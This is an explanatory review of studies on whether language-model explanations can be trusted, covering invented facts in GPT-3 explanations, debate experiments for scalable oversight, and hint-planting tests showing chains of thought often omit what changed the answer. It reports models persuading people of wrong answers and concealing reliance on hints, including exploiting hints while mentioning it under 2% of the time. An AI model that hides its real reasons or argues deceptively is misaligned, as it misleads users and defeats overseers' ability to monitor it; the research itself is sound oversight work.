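GPT-3's explanations were worse on harder questions. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) used sentences with a blank and two ways to fill it. They called a sentence hard if a RoBERTa model had rarely given the right answer a high probability during training. People and GPT-3 both received the correct answer and explained it with a general rule. On 100 easy sentences, GPT-3's rules supported the answer almost as well as the human ones. On 100 hard sentences, the human rules won judges' comparisons more often than GPT-3's, by about 40 percentage points. GPT-3's rules were as grammatical as the human ones on both sets.

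In one of the difficult sentences, Helen is curious about how a ball broke a window, because the blank ("ball" or "window") was hard. The answer is "window", since a hard window should not break. GPT-3 gave the rule that if X is hard and Y isn't, Y is more likely to break when X hits it. The rule is true and reads well, but it describes a hard ball breaking a window, so it supports the wrong answer. A reader has to solve the puzzle to notice this. Readers face the same difficulty with LSAT arguments.

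### Chain of thought

Models can also write their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final answer. Each example in the prompt contains such steps. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The steps show that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next problem concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers. When they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

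*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, from 16% to 47%, and says it has since become standard practice. In the original experiments, it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues tested why the steps help. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, it did no better than with ordinary examples. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. These results are some evidence that the answer depends on the content of the steps written before it, though later studies found that a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer.

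The researchers also read some of the chains written by a model called LaMDA. Of 50 that led to a right answer, 48 were sound and two reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that led to a wrong answer, 23 were almost correct, with a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step, and 27 had major errors. A careful reader could have found something wrong in every chain that ended in a wrong answer. However, a missing step is easy to overlook, and few arguments can be checked as mechanically as arithmetic.

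Reasoning before answering did not help with every kind of question. In *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that it lowered the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA from 80.6% to 73.7%. When the model explained its answer afterwards, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 80.8%.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted explanations to train smaller models on. If GPT-3 reached the right answer through a chain of thought, they could keep the chain. If it did not, they could supply the right answer and ask for a justification. This produced explanations for thousands of training questions from only seven human-written examples per task. The explanations looked alike, but some were steps that had led GPT-3 to an answer and others were arguments it had written for an answer it had missed. The best combination raised a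 small model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 63.1% to 64.5%.

### Explanations with invented facts

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) examined the explanations that GPT-3 and related models wrote when they were not given the answer. Because the models could answer incorrectly, Ye and Durrett could compare the explanations of right and wrong answers.

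The study used 250 test questions from each of three datasets. The first was synthetic. Each example had a short list of statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and a question, such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The right explanation always combines two of the statements. In the second, a version of HotpotQA, each question comes with four paragraphs, two of which are decoys. The third was e-SNLI.

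Four models answered the questions: OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 with further training on instructions and human feedback) and text-davinci-002, a stronger model in the same series. Each model was tested giving only an answer, giving an answer and then an explanation, and giving an explanation and then an answer. The table shows the accuracy of the two stronger models, averaged over several sets of examples.

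| Model and dataset | No explanation | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, synthetic | 54.8% | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.2% |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | 56.8% | 59.4% | 41.8% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | 72.0% | 81.1% | 86.9% |
| text-davinci-002, HotpotQA | 77.7% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| text-davinci-002, e-SNLI | 69.1% | 69.4% | 75.6% |

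Only text-davinci-002 did better on all three datasets when it explained before answering. Ye and Durrett could not say why, because no publication described how the model differed from InstructGPT.

They then scored the explanations in two ways, neither of which measures faithfulness. An explanation was factual if it agreed with the passage, and consistent if the answer followed from the explanation. In one HotpotQA case, InstructGPT's explanation was not factual because it gave a manga series 64 volumes instead of 24. The number 64 appeared in the passage next to a different title. In another case, InstructGPT correctly wrote that one man was born in 1835 and another in 1808 but then named the first as the older, so the explanation was factual but not consistent.

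Ye and Durrett scored a run in which InstructGPT answered the synthetic questions before explaining its answers. In that run, 54.8% of its answers were right and 51.6% of its explanations were factual. In 89.6% of cases, either the answer was right and the explanation was factual, or the answer was wrong and the explanation was not factual.

These percentages are enough to work out how often an answer with a factual explanation was right. Out of 250 answers, 137 were right, 129 had factual explanations, and 26 were mismatches. Adding 137 and 129 counts every answer that was both right and factually explained twice, and every mismatch once. If b is the number of answers that were both, then

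137 + 129 = 2b + 26

so b = 120. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Factual explanation | Explanation not factual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 120 | 17 | 137 |
| Wrong answer | 9 | 104 | 113 |
| Total | 129 | 121 | 250 |

Answers with a factual explanation were right 93% of the time (120 of 129), while those without one were right 14% of the time (17 of 121). Before reading the explanation, a reader could only have given an answer a 55% chance of being right. By the Bayes argument about explanations that look sound or unsound, these explanations are very useful, although nearly half of them contained false statements.

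The likely reason is that the model had already given its answer. Suppose the list states that James hangs out with Thomas and that Thomas is a plumber, and the model has answered that James hangs out with a student. To support that answer, it has to write that Thomas is a student, which is plainly false. True statements cannot establish a wrong answer, so the factual explanations given for nine wrong answers cannot have supported them.

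Checking only whether an explanation was consistent with its answer would have done little to identify wrong answers. InstructGPT's explanations were consistent in 95.2% of these cases, but by the same arithmetic, answers with consistent explanations were right 56% of the time, only slightly more often than answers overall. On e-SNLI, 98.8% of the explanations were consistent but only 62% of the answers were right, so at least 92 of the 95 wrong answers had explanations that supported them.

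The strength of the warning varied with the task and the order. These figures, all for InstructGPT, follow from Ye and Durrett's percentages in the same way:

| Questions and order | Right if the explanation is factual | Right if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, answer first | 93% | 14% |
| Synthetic, explanation first | 67% | 35% |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 73% | 12% |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | 76% | 6% |

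On the synthetic questions, when the model explained before answering, its explanations gave a much weaker warning of a wrong answer. The model could copy two true but irrelevant statements and then name the wrong person. Its explanations became more factual (72.8%) but less consistent (64.8%), so a reader would have had to check both factuality and consistency.

### Who checks the facts

A program could check the explanations for the synthetic questions, because every true statement appeared word for word in the passage. Ye and Durrett used it to select the first of InstructGPT's five most likely answers that had a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

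This was impossible for e-SNLI, where explanations often rely on common knowledge. Ye and Durrett used a rough substitute, the share v of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise, and combined it with the model's probabilities p for the three labels:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p̂ stands for the adjusted probabilities, softmax is a function that makes them add up to 1, and W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. With 128 such examples, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5%. Adjusting the probabilities without using the explanations gave 65.4%, so most of the improvement came from the model's confidence, and the explanations added about three percentage points. Bansal and colleagues had asked for this comparison with human readers, whereas here a computer program used the explanations.

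The check is much harder on LSAT questions. The argument for option C of the Mill Road question needs no invented facts. Its error is in what it infers from the facts, so a program that compared it with the passage would find no contradiction.

GPT-3 and InstructGPT are now outdated. They answered about half of fairly easy questions correctly, while five of the six large models that Ku tested in 2026 each answered more than 97% of about 1,000 LSAT questions correctly.

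Ku also ran a rough test of whether a model's reasoning on LSAT questions looks worse when its answer is wrong. The small model tested got only 57% of the larger set of questions right. Ku compared its reasoning with the official explanation of each of the five options, giving one point for the right verdict on an option and another for the right reason. The scores, divided by the maximum of ten, averaged 0.89 when the final answer was right and 0.47 when it was wrong.

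The scoring method accounts for part of this gap. Reasoning that endorses a wrong option and rejects the right one loses both points on each, so it cannot score above 0.6. The average was 0.47, so the reasoning usually lost points on the other three options as well. Some of those losses may be omissions rather than errors, because an option the model did not discuss also scored zero.

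## 2022–2023: people write the arguments that future AI might make

InstructGPT often defended a wrong answer by inventing a fact, which anyone could notice by comparing its explanation with the passage. AI safety researchers expected later models to argue for wrong answers much more skilfully. They wanted to know how people would cope, but had no such models to test. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested having people play the AI systems in the experiments. They described this as a variant of the Wizard of Oz method in which the participants would know this.

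Many of these experiments test a proposal from 2018 called debate. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the side with the right answer should usually win. On the Mill Road question, one system might defend option C by arguing that drivers notice dangers that accident figures miss. The other could reply that this argument ignores traffic, which fell by half, so each journey became riskier whatever drivers feel. Some LSAT participants also saw arguments for two answers, but neither was written in reply to the other.

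### Opposing arguments about a long story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each text came with multiple-choice questions, and for each question the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A writer argued for one of the two in at most 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge picked a wrong one they had defended, so they had good reason to make wrong answers convincing.

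One question asks how a space pilot named Si showed humility. The argument for the right answer is that he did not expect anyone in a glamorous bar to recognise him. The argument for the wrong answer is that he did not care for the gold watch he received at a banquet and would have preferred something practical. Both arguments quote the story, so a judge cannot settle the question by looking for invented facts.

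The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. At 250 words a minute, they could read fewer than 400 of its 5,000 words. They saw the story alone, with quotations for both answers, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

Judges were more accurate with the quotations, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had misled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. Accuracy followed the same order on the other questions. It was 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points lower with the quotations and arguments than with just the quotations, depending on the type of question, but Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear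 effect.

The quotations resemble expert-written highlights, which did not improve accuracy when Bansal and colleagues tested them on reviews. But a review is short enough to read in full. A judge with a 5,000-word story and a 90-second limit gains a lot from knowing where to look, and clicking on a quotation opened the story at that place.

The arguments gave judges more to read but little help in identifying the right answer. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. But arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length was not a useful clue. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

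### A round of counter-arguments

The arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, although debate is supposed to work by letting each side expose the other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to add a counter-argument to each existing argument. They also chose better judges by keeping the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

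Judges again did no better with arguments. With the counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, and they abstained on the rest. With only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was significant.

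Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Members of the research team read four of the stories and rated how close each argument came to the best possible one for its side. Arguments for right answers averaged 7.5 out of 10, and those for wrong answers averaged 7.2. These ratings measure the writers' skill, not how convincing the arguments were, but they show that the writers put similar effort into both sides.

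The questions may also have been unsuitable. Some were about interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer could fairly defend either answer. Others had a plainly false answer, but a judge could still find it hard to confirm that it was false. One wrong answer was that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The opposing writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, so a judge would have had to search the whole story.

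### Debaters who had read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of stories but did not let judges read them. The judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The judges could ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument.

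The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has read the story. The adviser defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge does not know which. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge. The LSAT participants who saw an argument for the model's top answer were too, except that they could not ask questions.

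Judges received a score but earned the same hourly pay whatever it was. The score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Saying "50%" at the start scores −1. The formula therefore punishes confident mistakes heavily and long conversations slightly.

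Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single human adviser (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty. Judges' average score was −0.89 in debates. With a single adviser it was −1.24, lower than they would have scored by answering "50%" and ending the session.

Single advisers quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters combined, but they could choose what to leave out. In 52% of the single-adviser sessions that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

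This contradicts the results of Parrish and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because their judges could look at the story, while these judges depended entirely on the debaters. The debates also had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another reply. The experiment shows that two opposing experts were better than one unreliable expert. But it had no group of judges who saw only quotations, so it does not show that the experts' arguments helped more than the quoted evidence alone would have.

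### GPT-4 in the experts' place

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4 in both set-ups but kept people as judges, debate no longer had an advantage.

| Who argued | Two opposing debaters | Single adviser | Adviser defends right answer | Adviser defends wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

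The figures are judges' accuracy. The 88% assumes that exactly half of the human advisers' sessions involved a wrong answer.

Human experts defending wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13%. Judges were even more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie or get it to argue well for the other answer, either of which revealed that it was defending the wrong one. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, no such sign appeared, and judges remained unsure.

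GPT-4 was also a weak debater. Refuting a false claim depends on finding the decisive passage, but GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human experts. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

The sessions were too few to establish that the choice of writer reverses the result. Debate was 10 points better than a single adviser with human experts and 2 points worse with GPT-4, a difference of 12 points. With 154, 96, 87 and 76 sessions in the four conditions, its standard error is about

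√(0.84·0.16/154 + 0.74·0.26/96 + 0.78·0.22/87 + 0.80·0.20/76) ≈ 8 points

so chance could account for it. The difference for wrong answers is more secure. Judges were 27 points less accurate with human advisers than with GPT-4, and the standard error is about 9 points if half of the sessions involved a wrong answer.

The better adviser for the judge also depends on how often the advice is right. In the experiment, half of it was right, and judges did better with GPT-4. If 90% of the advice were right and the accuracies in the last two columns stayed the same, judges would be right 85% of the time with the human experts and 75% with GPT-4. Judges would do equally well with either adviser if about two thirds of the advice were right. In practice, those accuracies would change too, because judges who expected mostly good advice would be less suspicious.

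Experimenters who hire skilled people to argue for wrong answers may therefore exaggerate the danger of the models available at the time, but they may need such writers to prepare for better models. The same applies to the LSAT arguments.

GPT-4's result may understate the risk. The researchers told it to defend an answer that it could often have identified as wrong, and they note that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at deceiving people. A model that is mistaken isn't trying to deceive, so its explanation may not show the same signs.

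The study has other limitations. The researchers began collecting human debates in February 2023 but added the single adviser only in June and GPT-4 in July, by which time the group of participants had partly changed. The judges also had more practice with human debates than with single advisers or AI. After the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the advantage of human debate over a single human adviser was only just significant (p = 0.0487). The participants were also not typical users of AI, since all nineteen came from one university and most were experienced debaters.

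### What happened when AI debaters improved

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI debaters on questions from the same collection, again without letting the judges read the stories. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with two opposing debaters, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The ten-point gap between debate and a single adviser was the same as with human experts in 2023, which supports using skilled people as stand-ins for later models.

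Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI was, using a model as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser, arguing for one answer unopposed, made it less accurate. The single-adviser result fits what Bansal and colleagues had warned about, explanations that are only convincing.

In these experiments, judges needed help partly because they could not see the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges always did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But when nothing was hidden from them, as on LSAT questions, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

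People also bring their own beliefs to the claims they judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two debaters argued opposing sides, but hardly changed with a single adviser (61.4% to 60.0%). The session counts in the paper imply that, with a single adviser, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. GPT-4 had rarely misled judges about the stories, but GPT-4o talked people out of about half of the correct judgements it argued against.

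Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, the two groups started from different levels, and their final scores differed by only nine points. The percentages suggest groups of roughly 80 to 90 people, so this final difference could be due to chance. When models acted as judges and the researchers had not given them any beliefs about the topic, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

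A single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half of the time is a weak baseline for judging debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model defended its own solution to a programming or logic problem and a second model criticised it. The critic improved a weaker model's judgements in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. A single criticism brought most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Cooperation may work better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative exchange between two models helped weaker model judges more than debate did in 10 of 12 conditions.

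Style can also sway the people who judge a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as jargon, extra length and faulty logic moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Models have since become better than at least some human writers at arguing for wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Claude was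 also slightly more persuasive when arguing for right answers (88.6% against 85.1%).

These human persuaders were ordinary online participants who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. They were not comparable to a university debate team, so the experiment does not show that Claude could have beaten the experts of 2023. Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point with each question, mainly because people became harder to persuade of wrong answers, while the human persuaders' influence stayed the same. Even so, researchers who hired such participants today to write the arguments a capable AI might make would probably underestimate how often the AI could mislead people, at least at first.

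## 2023–2026: whether generated explanations report the model's real reasons

A current language model can easily write that option A weakens the councillor's argument because traffic on Mill Road fell by more than accidents did. This explanation is correct, but it may be unfaithful, since the model might have picked A because of a clue in the prompt.

Because researchers cannot look up a model's reasons, they test for effects they would expect if its explanation were faithful. They can introduce a known influence on the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it, change the stated reasoning and see whether the answer changes too, or give the explanation to an observer and see whether it helps predict the model's other answers.

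### Planting a hint

Suppose a model picks option A for Mill Road. Researchers ask the question again, adding only that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The professor's opinion very probably caused the switch. An explanation that discusses only how well drivers know the road leaves out that cause.

In tests of this kind in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert. Models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned the features, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Young also describes *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two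 tests of academic knowledge. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a reader cannot assume that a longer chain discloses more. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download:

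1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Young kept the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option. There were 10,276 of these, leaving aside a hint that only reordered the options.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged its reliance on the hint.

It did in 69.7% of cases overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of hint.

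| Hint | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Models also varied, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and their size explained little of the difference.

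DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The choice of judge certainly affects the result. When Young also tried a method that accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords and passed only the rest to a panel of models, the rate for the professor's hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Unlike a stricter judge, a keyword search can count reasoning as an acknowledgement even if it mentions the professor and then presents the answer as the result of independent thought. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

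Young asked each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have switched to the hinted option by chance. In those cases the hint hadn't influenced the answer, but Young would still have counted the reasoning as unfaithful if it didn't mention the hint.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in their final answer in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who reads only the final answer, as many users do, would usually not learn about the hint. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one option, so their final answers had little need to explain the choice.

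### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Planting a hint can show whether an explanation leaves out a known cause, but not whether the reasons it does give had any effect. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by interfering with the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question.

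In one test, researchers cut off the model's chain of reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning did not decide the answer. In another test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. One problem described a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had originally multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

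The table shows three of the eight sets. Reliance is 0 if the change to the reasoning never affects the answer, and is higher the more often it does.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance (cutting) | Reliance (mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

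LogiQA, drawn from the Chinese civil service exam, is the closest of the eight tasks to the LSAT. Its reliance scores were the second highest, yet chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. So a chain of thought can influence the answer and still be poor reasoning. On the easy science questions, the model's answer was mostly settled before it wrote anything.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and, like Wei and colleagues earlier, found no gain in accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed when a model reworded the reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning does not seem to come from information encoded in the specific wording.

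Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model often knows the answer already. If so, the best models of 2026, which get almost every LSAT question right, may have settled on an answer before they write any reasoning. The reasons they then write could still be accurate, but cutting the text would no longer show whether they are. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that each of their tests can rule out only one way of being unfaithful, since nobody has a record of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text.

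### When an explanation leaves out the hint

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then replaced the failed explanations with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60% of the time, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint. They argue that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a few sentences cannot list everything that influenced a model.

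Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let x be the Mill Road question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Let xₕ be the question with the professor's hint and cₕ the reasoning the model writes after seeing the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, C, the average effects are

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

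The direct effect is what the hint does when the reasoning stays the same. To measure the indirect effect, Zaman and Srivastava remove the hint but keep the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint present. If C is still more likely than before, the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor's hint, they found an indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning did not mention the professor. But for a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, an answer key hidden in the question's data had a negative indirect effect.

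An argument about drivers' knowledge of the road could thus be one of the real causes of the model's answer, even though the explanation doesn't mention the professor who prompted that argument. Whether such an explanation counts as faithful depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. But for someone deciding whether to trust answer C, knowing about the professor is more important than knowing about the argument.

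Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question up to 128 times. For one model, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor in close to 90% of cases, which they take as further evidence that single explanations are merely incomplete. But this would also happen if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Most users see only one explanation. The model that checked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the dots test on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

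### Which sentences the model used

Even if reasoning text influences the answer, readers may misunderstand how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people with university degrees read reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target.

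The researchers had found the right answers by experiment. They deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model generate the target sentence again with no randomness in its word choice. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. They did better on text from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on text from Qwen-3 (20.9%, which is below chance). Experience with AI and a background in science or engineering made no difference.

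One question shows why the test is hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without this remark, the model started to plan what to calculate instead of stating the length of a sprint. A natural but wrong choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

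The restatement made no difference because the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem itself. Participants who chose the restatement were wrong about what triggered the next sentence, but they may still have been right about why the model used 60 metres as the length of a sprint. The experiment shows that people cannot reconstruct, sentence by sentence, how a model produces its text. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand the model's reasons for its final answer, which Levy and colleagues did not ask about.

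*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show how text can lead to a right answer without explaining it. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. Before each loss, they can read the board and add one word. They would write down results they need later, but not every calculation behind them, and they might use abbreviations that only they understand. Someone else reading the board would see what the solver needed to continue, which may be much less than all the work the solver did. A language model also produces its text in small steps and carries only that text from one step to the next.

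The analogy explains why reasoning text can be incomplete. It gives less support to the idea that the words mean something different to the model. If they did, accuracy should have dropped when Lanham and colleagues reworded the text, and it hardly did. But they tested a 2023 model, and later training methods that reward only the final answer do less to keep the reasoning readable.

### Predicting the model's other answers

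An explanation can omit a great deal and still tell an observer what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this idea into a measurement. A model reads the profile of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge a similar patient, for example an older one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is

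NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% of the time with them. The explanations reduce its mistakes from 20 in 100 to 15, so the NSG is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means the explanations do not help, and a negative value means they mislead the predictor. The NSG divides by the room for improvement because a model that is already easy to predict leaves little for an explanation to add.

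The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and most pairs were real entries that differed in at most two features. Five other models acted as predictors. Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%).

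Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The actual NSG was 35.6%, so randomness explains only some of the mistakes.

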